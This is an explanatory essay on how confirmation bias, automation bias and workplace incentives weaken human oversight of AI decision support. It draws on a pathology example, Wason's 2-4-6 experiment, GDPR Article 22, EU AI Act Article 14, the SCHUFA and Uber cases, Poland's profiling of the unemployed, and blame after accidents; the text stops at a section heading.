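# Confirmation bias in AI decision support and whether human oversight keeps meaningful control

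## How a person decides with an AI recommendation

Decision support software gives a recommendation, score or prediction to a person who makes the decision. Pathologists and radiologists use it to read medical images, lenders to assess applicants, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Leaving the final say to a person is usually called human oversight. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that a fully autonomous system may be neither desirable nor legally feasible in medicine, because lives are at stake and liability for a machine's mistakes is complicated. They prefer systems that leave the final judgement to the medical expert.

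An expert who can reject a recommendation may still not control the outcome. People tend to accept advice that agrees with what they already think, and the right to reject advice is of little use to someone who cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

### One decision from start to finish

A pathologist looks at a stained slice of tissue and estimates its tumour cell percentage, the share of its cells that are tumour cells. Counting every cell would be most accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates for the same slide often differ considerably. The percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). If a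 pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls below a test's minimum, the test can give a false negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The pathologist here is the reviewer, the person who receives the recommendation and may accept or reject it. Suppose she looks at the slide and estimates 40 per cent. This estimate, made before she sees the recommendation, is her first judgement. The software then displays 60 per cent. She looks again and enters 50 per cent.

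AI advice is congruent if it agrees with the person's first judgement and incongruent if it contradicts it. This distinction is clear for yes-or-no questions, but percentages require a threshold. In an experiment with pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues set the threshold at a difference of 15 percentage points. With a first judgement of 40%, a recommendation of 45% would therefore be congruent and one of 60% incongruent.

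Outside experiments, there is usually no record of the reviewer's first judgement. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, the reviewer may never form a judgement of their own before seeing it. The software's number is then the first information the reviewer has, and people tend to give disproportionate weight to what they learn first, which psychologists call anchoring.

### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

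Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and trust information that supports what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, stresses that people are usually unaware they are doing this. They build a one-sided case, much as an attorney does on purpose by presenting only the evidence that helps a client, and they sometimes do so on questions in which they have no stake.

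The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

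Most of the students guessed something narrower. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that her numbers fit the rule, and announced that the rule was to add two each time. None of these sets could have revealed her mistake, because any set that goes up in twos also fits the real rule, which was only that the numbers go up. The set 2-4-7 would have revealed it. Only six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who first announced a wrong rule had averaged fewer than four. The six had also tried much harder to disprove their own guesses. Their ratio of sets that contradicted a stated reason to sets that fit one averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the 22.

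Correction from outside helped a good deal. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them got it right at the next attempt, once Wason had told them that they were mistaken. He was aware of how artificial this was: "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". (A recent variant by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, has a chatbot supply the sets of numbers and uses a different hidden rule.)

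Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, attribute the students' choices to a positive test strategy rather than a wish to be proved right. A positive test strategy means testing cases that fit one's own hypothesis, and it is often sensible. It fails in the 2-4-6 task because the true rule ("goes up") covers every case that fits the guess ("goes up in twos"), so no positive test can refute the guess. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too broad. A positive test such as 1-3-5 would then refute it, while sets that did not go up in twos never could. Whether the strategy works therefore depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, which the person testing it does not know in advance.

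The pathologist can make the same mistake. If she believes a sample is rich in tumour and checks by zooming in on the densest patches, she will find plenty of tumour cells there whether they make up 40 per cent of the sample or 25 per cent.

### When the advice agrees and when it conflicts

Wason's students chose their own evidence, whereas a reviewer receives a recommendation without looking for it. Two tendencies besides confirmation bias may then affect her decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself, whatever one believed before. It produces errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a person.

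| Tendency | If the advice agrees with the first judgement | If the advice conflicts with the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The reviewer accepts it readily and becomes more confident | The reviewer discounts it and stays close to the first judgement |
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts it without checking | The reviewer drops the first judgement and follows the advice |
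| Algorithm aversion | The reviewer gives it little credit and keeps the first judgement anyway | The reviewer rejects it |

When an AI recommendation agrees with a reviewer's initial view, her yes-or-no decision provides almost no evidence of which tendency influenced her, because automation bias, confirmation bias and algorithm aversion all lead to the same answer. When the recommendation conflicts with her view, automation bias leads her to accept it, but confirmation bias and algorithm aversion both lead her to keep her initial answer, so the decision can't distinguish between those two. To tell all three apart, a researcher needs cases of both kinds and a finer measure than whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation.

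Rosbach and colleagues isolate automation bias by counting only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. If a pathologist correctly estimates that 20 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, the software estimates 40 and she revises her answer to 30, she has moved the sample from the right side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong one. Confirmation bias cannot explain this change, because the advice contradicted her first estimate.

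It can still be reasonable to discount a recommendation that is far from one's own estimate. If the pathologist has looked carefully at the slide and the software's figure is very different from hers, that is some evidence that the software has misread it. She is biased when she judges the recommendation only by its distance from her own view and stops checking the tissue to find out which is wrong.

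### Weight on advice

Weight on advice is how far a person moves from the first judgement towards the recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). For numerical estimates the formula is:

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The pathologist's first judgement was 40, the AI's estimate was 60 and her final estimate was 50. She ended 10 points from where she began and 10 points from the advice, so the weight is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The weight would have been 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had moved to 60.

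An older version of the measure divides (final − first) by (AI − first). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the newer version. The two give the same result as long as the final estimate falls between the first judgement and the advice. Outside that range, the older version drops below 0 or rises above 1, which is awkward for statistics but does show that something odd has happened. The newer version always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. With a first judgement of 40 and advice of 60, final estimates of 45 and 30 both give a weight of 0.25, although at 30 the pathologist has moved away from the advice. Neither version gives a weight when the advice matches the first judgement exactly and the reviewer keeps it, because the formula divides zero by zero, so complete agreement goes unmeasured even though it is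 the case in which a reviewer has least reason to think again.

Rosbach and colleagues cite research on advice-taking according to which a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. This weight also assumes that the adviser and the reviewer are about equally accurate. If one is clearly more accurate, that one's estimate should count for more. In practice, people move only about 0.3 of the way toward the advice on average, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system averaged about 0.54. A high or low weight is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, but a reviewer who gives more weight to advice that agrees with their own estimate than to equally good advice that disagrees would suggest confirmation bias.

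### False confirmation

The pathologist again begins at 40, but this time the software's recommendation is 45 and she settles on 44, further from the true figure of 25. She has moved 4 points and is 1 point from the recommendation, so the weight is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

This is false confirmation, in which a recommendation strengthens a wrong first judgement by being wrong in the same way. Her first estimate was 15 points too high, the software's was 20 points too high, and her final estimate is 19 points too high. The weight of 0.8 makes the change look larger than it was. She moved only 4 points, and for most purposes 40 and 44 would lead to the same decision. A genetic test that required, say, 30 per cent tumour cells would wrongly go ahead on this sample in either case. The greater harm is that her first estimate was uncertain and a second look might have corrected it, but she now has what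 appears to be a second opinion in her favour.

A reviewer can reasonably take comfort when an AI system agrees with her if their errors are independent. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. With independent errors, both will be right in 64 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 4, so when they agree they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94 per cent. If instead the system errs on exactly the cases where the reviewer errs, the two always agree, and their shared answer is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than the reviewer alone. A pathologist and a program that both mistake densely packed immune cells for tumour would be closer to this second situation. The pathologist cannot tell from a single slide which situation she is in.

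### Formal authority and substantive control

In every version of the example, the pathologist decides what goes into the report, so she has formal authority, the recognised right to make or change the decision. Substantive control is more demanding. It is the practical ability to detect a wrong recommendation and change the outcome because of it. The number of overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) is a poor guide to whether a reviewer has substantive control, because someone who rejected every fifth recommendation at random would override often without being able to tell which recommendations were wrong.

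To have substantive control, a person needs relevant information, competence, time, a view formed independently of the system, and the power to act without penalty. The pathologist needs to see the tissue itself, and preferably to know where the software tends to fail, because she cannot check a bare "45 per cent" on a form. She also needs to be able to make a decent estimate unaided. She needs time because a ten-second glance may not settle a doubt that a careful count would.

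An independent view is easy to lose. If a clinician sees the software's number before she looks at the slide, her own estimate may be partly based on it, and agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the number is right. Penalties for disagreeing can also be informal. If a hospital requires a written justification for every override and none for acceptance, she can still disagree, but it takes more work than agreeing, and on a busy day that may be enough to make her accept the recommendation.

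A serious failure in any one of these conditions can leave a reviewer with authority in name only. A reviewer who cannot interpret the slide gains nothing from unlimited time, and even a skilled reviewer needs to see the slide. Meeting all the conditions only makes it possible to catch an error. A reviewer who sees that the system agrees with her has no prompt to check for one, even if she is able to. When both are wrong in the same way, she still has the authority to change the decision but no apparent reason to do so.

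## The view that a person with the final say keeps control

European lawmakers have mostly held that a person who can reject an AI system's recommendation controls the decision. Engineers and lawyers often call this person a "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes an active part in the system's operation, from a human on the loop, who supervises it and steps in only when necessary. A pathologist who enters the final percentage for every slide is in the loop.

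People who hold this view claim that the person with the final say can do several things the software cannot, and that these are enough to make the decision hers even if she doesn't catch every mistake.

### What a person adds

Suppose a bank's software gives a low credit score to a man who missed three payments last year. The loan officer learns that the man was in hospital at the time and has paid promptly since. The software has no record of the hospital stay, and a better model trained on the same payment records would have none either. The loan officer can use facts that the system's builders did not think to collect.

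A person can also answer for the result, for example by losing a licence to practise or giving evidence to a tribunal, which a program cannot do. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* links "meaningful human control" to attempts to bridge that gap. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises an influential account of such control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They hold that a system should respond to relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can take responsibility for the consequences. Assigning each decision to a named reviewer is the simplest way to make sure there is such a person.

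Someone who wants to object to a decision needs a listener who can change it. If fraud software flags a driver for an odd route, for example, the driver may be able to explain that the road was closed. In a case against the taxi platform Ola, a Dutch court found that drivers were subject to automated decision-making. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge it was the first time a court had found this of workers. The finding gave the drivers the right to demand human intervention, give their point of view and appeal (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

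Rejecting an absurd result is the least demanding of these abilities. If the tumour software displayed 90 per cent for a slide that was mostly blank glass, the pathologist could reject the figure without knowing how the program works.

Context and the power to refuse absurd results directly support substantive control, because they help a reviewer catch wrong recommendations. Accountability, by contrast, mostly determines who answers for an error afterwards. A hospital can hold a pathologist responsible for an error she had no realistic chance of noticing, but this gives it no better control over the outcome.

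### Why lawmakers chose it

The idea is older than modern AI. France's data protection act of 1978 barred administrative and private decisions that assessed someone's behaviour based solely on an automated profile, and a European directive of 1995 included a similar rule. The European Commission (1992), in the memorandum to its amended proposal for that directive, worried that human decision-makers may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. The drafters therefore knew about over-reliance, but their remedy was still to require a human decision.

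Lawmakers had practical reasons to give a person the final say. A legislature cannot list in advance every way a credit model or diagnostic program will fail, but it can require that a person be there to deal with unforeseen failures. Negligence law, professional discipline and administrative appeals already apply to people. A rule requiring human involvement also lets banks and hospitals keep using systems that a stricter law might have banned.

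### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions.

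Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If any human participation took a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve". In lecture slides, Zwenne (2022) quotes guidelines from the European data protection authorities that address this problem. Under the guidelines, when an automated process in effect produces a recommendation, the decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account. Zwenne concludes that the intervention must be more than symbolic. The Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) has published stricter advice, under which an official's intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the automated process works and understands how it shapes the final decision.

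The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company that properly involves a person no longer owes the applicant the right under that paragraph to contest the result. The drafters seem to have assumed that applicants need less protection when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

### SCHUFA and the score that others follow

Often one company calculates a score and another decides how to act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied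 information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender, which had made one, usually could not explain the score.

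A loan officer's right to ignore a score was not enough to keep the decision out of Article 22, because the Court relied on what lenders actually did. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. This finding does not show whether any one loan officer deferred to the score, since an officer who would have refused nearly all the same applicants without it would have the same record as one who simply followed it.

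### What the Uber decisions required

Uber drivers went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to get information about automated decisions to deactivate their accounts. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions. On 4 April 2023 the court rejected that defence and found that the employees' reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

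According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the intervention must be carried out by a person who is authorised and competent to change the decision. Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, and the fourth had not shown enough. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the litigation, adds that the court could cite no examples or numbers of drivers whom Uber's risk team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases had then depended on a conversation. It also reports a finding that human intervention had been meaningful in all cases, which the Amsterdam District Court reached in 2021, before the appeal. The two courts therefore disagreed about whether the same reviewers had intervened meaningfully.

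In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the breach to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore does little to clarify how much a reviewer must do when one is involved. TechSpot reports that Uber has appealed and maintains that it never deactivated anyone permanently without human review.

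The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance is more specific. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it. However, Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions.

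### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14(1) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(3) lets the provider (the company that supplies the system) build in the oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to put in place.

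The abilities of the overseer appear in Article 14(4). If the pathologist's software counted as high-risk, they would apply to her roughly as follows.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | The pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the software sometimes mistakes immune cells for tumour |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Knows that people tend to follow the number on the screen |
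| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether 45 per cent refers to the whole slide or one region |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can enter 25 when the software displays 45 |
| 4(e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Can switch it off if it misreads a whole batch |

The AI Act names automation bias explicitly, which is unusual for a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, are doubtful about what the clause achieves. It obliges providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but time pressure on a hospital ward or a badly designed screen can also cause over-reliance, and the clause does not deal adequately with design and context. Laux and Ruschemeier also find the duty hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual mentions automation bias much more easily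 than whether a reviewer had it in mind when making a decision.

Article 14(4) requires only that people be able to check, but Article 14(5) requires them to do so for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

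The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The wording of Article 14 appears not to have changed, based on the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

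### The UK committee on mere presence

In 2025, Parliament loosened the UK's version of the GDPR. While the change was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained that it would let organisations make more decisions by automated means alone, as long as the people affected could make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the outcome. How well this protects people depends on the quality of the human intervention.

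Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The Committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, it argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

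The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to strengthen the UK GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, as Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The deadline for a government response has passed without any commitments, as Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes.

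### Proof that anyone uses the power

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but Article 14 does not require evidence that she has ever done so or would do so when it mattered. Other parts of the Act require technical documentation of the oversight measures, automatic logs of the system's operation, and overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified the results. But the Act has no general requirement to record what a reviewer thought before she saw the output, how often she disagreed with it, or whether she was right to disagree. If a hospital's pathologists accepted every recommendation for a year, the hospital could have all the required records, and an inspector could not tell from them whether the software had been right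 every time.

The GDPR is somewhat more demanding here because a company must be able to show that it complies, which is why Uber's missing evidence mattered in Amsterdam. But a court checks this only after someone complains, and the published rules do not say what a good record of review would contain. McClune (2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Act in *AI's human in the loop means you*, saying that companies must find a competent person with authority but nobody tells them how.

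In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, written for a training company, Hennis (2026) proposes that a reviewer should reach a different outcome from the system "often enough to prove the route is real". This would be a mistake as a legal test. If the system is nearly always right, a conscientious reviewer will rarely disagree with it, and a manager could meet a target for disagreements by having staff reject good recommendations. A useful record would show whether the recommendations that reviewers overrode were the wrong ones.

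Defenders of the final say can fairly reply that the law starts with the reviewer's powers because nothing else can work without them. A pathologist who cannot change the number has no control, however well she reads slides. They can also point to a trend, since the Amsterdam court, the Dutch regulator and the Joint Committee have all asked for more than a person's presence. Many experiments have now tested whether reviewers who have the power use it well.

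### Advice that the reviewer already agreed with

The legal tests are all based on the idea that oversight fails when the person follows the machine, but in false confirmation the person forms a judgement first and the software then seems to confirm it. The pathologist's own estimate was 40 per cent, and she entered 44 because the software's 45 seemed to confirm it. The true figure was 25. She arguably over-relied on the software's output, and the wording of Article 14(4)(b) could cover this. But the clause describes over-reliance as automation bias, and a pathologist who asks herself whether she deferred to the software can truthfully answer that she had her own figure first.

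The other rules have the same weakness. Her decision is not solely automated under Article 22, because she examined the tissue and had the authority and competence to enter a different result. She would probably also pass the Joint Committee's test, since she formed her view before the system could shape it. But a rule that protects a reviewer's judgement from the machine also shields any prejudice in it. A benefits officer who already suspects a claimant when he receives a high fraud score could pass these tests too. He may know how the score works, have all the time he needs and feel no pressure to accept it, and still read the file for signs of guilt.

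Article 14(4)(a) is more promising than the clause on automation bias. If the pathologist knows that the software misclassifies immune cells as tumour, she has a reason to look again even when its result matches hers. But she has to remember this when she feels most sure, and the provider has to have already discovered the weakness. Separate verification by a second person, as in Article 14(5), would also help if that person did not share the first person's belief, but the clause covers only biometric matches.

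Defenders of this view can reasonably reply that the pathologist would have been wrong without the software, so it seems unfair to count her error as a failure of AI oversight. Medicine and public administration had second opinions and appeals long before they had decision support, and still have them. This reply works if the software did not change what she did, but it fails if she had doubts and would have recounted or asked a colleague had the number on the screen not reassured her.

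The better answer from defenders of this view is contestability, which means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it. That person does not share the reviewer's prior belief and has good reason to look for evidence against it. Correction from outside helped Wason's students, and a claimant can similarly correct the benefits officer by producing a missing bank statement. This works only if the officer, or preferably a colleague who has not yet formed a view, is willing to listen.

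That requires the claimant to know there is something to contest. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority that PPC Land cites, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them. In the pathologist's case, knowing one's rights would not be enough, because a patient cannot tell from a report that the 44 per cent in it should have been 25.

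## The view that the final say is often only formal

Critics of human oversight agree that a reviewer needs the power to reject a recommendation. They argue that in many workplaces reviewers formally have this power but rarely use it, mostly because of how their employers have organized the work.

Suppose a job centre gives its staff software that scores each unemployed person, and a caseworker must approve or change the score. She sees the score but not how the software reached it, so she has trouble telling whether it is wrong. Other people are waiting, and approving the score takes one click, while changing it means writing a justification that her supervisor may question. After a year of this, she is out of practice at assessing anyone without a score. She ends up approving nearly everything, but she is still held responsible when a decision turns out badly.

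The steps reinforce one another, but the evidence for them is uneven, and some of it comes from control rooms and cockpits rather than offices.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The part of the argument about lost skill is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when engineers automate an industrial plant and leave an operator to watch it and take over if it fails. The engineers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, yet they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

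Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may be out of practice at running the plant by hand. He also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

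Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a caseworker can tick a box to confirm that she has read a file without taking in what it says.

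Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator is given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check that it is deciding well. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the person cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the decision, it is unclear which answer to follow when the person and the computer disagree.

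Only some of this applies to decision support. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a pathologist has a new slide to examine each time. She can also compare the software's figure with the tissue itself, which is easier than checking in real time whether a fast computer has followed its rules. The point about skill applies better, because a pathologist who always sees the software's number first gets little practice at estimating unaided and never finds out how good her own estimate would have been. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and a hospital could similarly have pathologists assess a few slides a day without the software. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step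 in.

### What it costs to disagree

A skilled reviewer may still approve a recommendation she thinks is wrong if rejecting it would cause her enough trouble. Suppose a caseworker faces a yes-or-no decision, and a mistake causes her an hour of trouble whether she accepted the software's answer or overrode it. If nothing else matters to her, she should override whenever she thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right.

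Now suppose every override also requires a written justification, which takes her 15 minutes. If p is her estimate of the chance that the software is wrong, accepting its answer takes 60p minutes of her time on average, and overriding it takes 15 + 60(1 − p). Overriding takes less time only if p is above 0.625. If her supervisor treats a mistaken override as twice as serious as a mistaken acceptance, the 60 in the second expression becomes 120 and the threshold rises to 0.75. A caseworker who is 70 per cent sure that the software is wrong will then approve its answer.

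The caseworker in this example has no automation bias. She has formed her own view and trusts it, and she approves the answer because approval is less trouble. A training course on over-reliance would not change her decision. The effect is stronger if the people she assesses have no way to complain, because wrongly accepting an answer then has no consequences for her, and her conscience is her only reason to override it. Most caseworkers do have a conscience, so the calculation is exaggerated, but it explains why critics pay so much attention to a rule that looks like ordinary paperwork.

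### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland used a system of this kind in its job centres from 2014 to 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) describe it in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The software sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. A hidden formula gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and combined the points into two totals, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to return to it. Cut-offs for these totals then determined the group. People in the second group could apply for a wide range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third had no right to the regular programmes, and the alternatives were hardly available.

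Caseworkers had the final say, but they had to justify a choice only if it differed from the software's, and they changed fewer than 4 per cent of the results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article published by a group that monitors automated decisions, cites early statistics that put the figure at just under 1 per cent. It reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The article does not give the minutes spent per case, so the claim about time is harder to assess than the override rate.

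Trust in the software does not seem to explain the low figures. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics. They found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and attributed this partly to government policy and to how the job centres were organised. *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' notice for a later seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes staff as "over-relying" on the algorithm's advice. That fairly describes what they did, but people can rely on advice without believing it.

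Some caseworkers also influenced the outcome less visibly, by choosing answers during the interview that would steer the software towards the result they wanted. The statistics then showed no override, even though a caseworker who did this to get a client into a training programme had a degree of substantive control.

The same method could let a caseworker's prejudice affect the result. If she had already decided that a man did not really want a job, she could choose answers that fitted this view, perhaps without realising it, and the software might then place him in the third group. The result would seem to support her opinion, although she had supplied two thirds of the answers behind it. This false confirmation would give her no reason to override the result. The man would be badly placed to correct her, because the Ministry of Labour advised staff to conceal the questionnaire and its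 answer choices from interviewees, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018). AlgorithmWatch reports that the law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention, though many complained through general administrative law.

### Who takes the blame

Supporters of giving a human the final say value having a named person who can answer for a decision. Critics reply that this person may be blamed for something she could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

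One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane eventually tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

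American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly, so they may have lacked the practice that Bainbridge thought operators would lose.

Elish found a similar pattern after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early headlines blamed on human error. Operators had shut off the remaining emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room did not directly display the cooling water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them.

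Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also chose well-known accidents, which can show that people sometimes blame the wrong party but not how often. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to be blamed in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

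A wrongful arrest in Detroit is closer to decision support. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how the city's police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief attributed the arrest to "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

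Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose the system. He is right that anyone who gives detectives a tool with that error rate is depending on them to reject almost every match. But the detectives could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, whereas the Air France pilots had minutes to act on confusing signals. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated more thoroughly. They had more substantive control than the term "crumple zone" suggests, and they failed to use it.

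### What the policies ask of people

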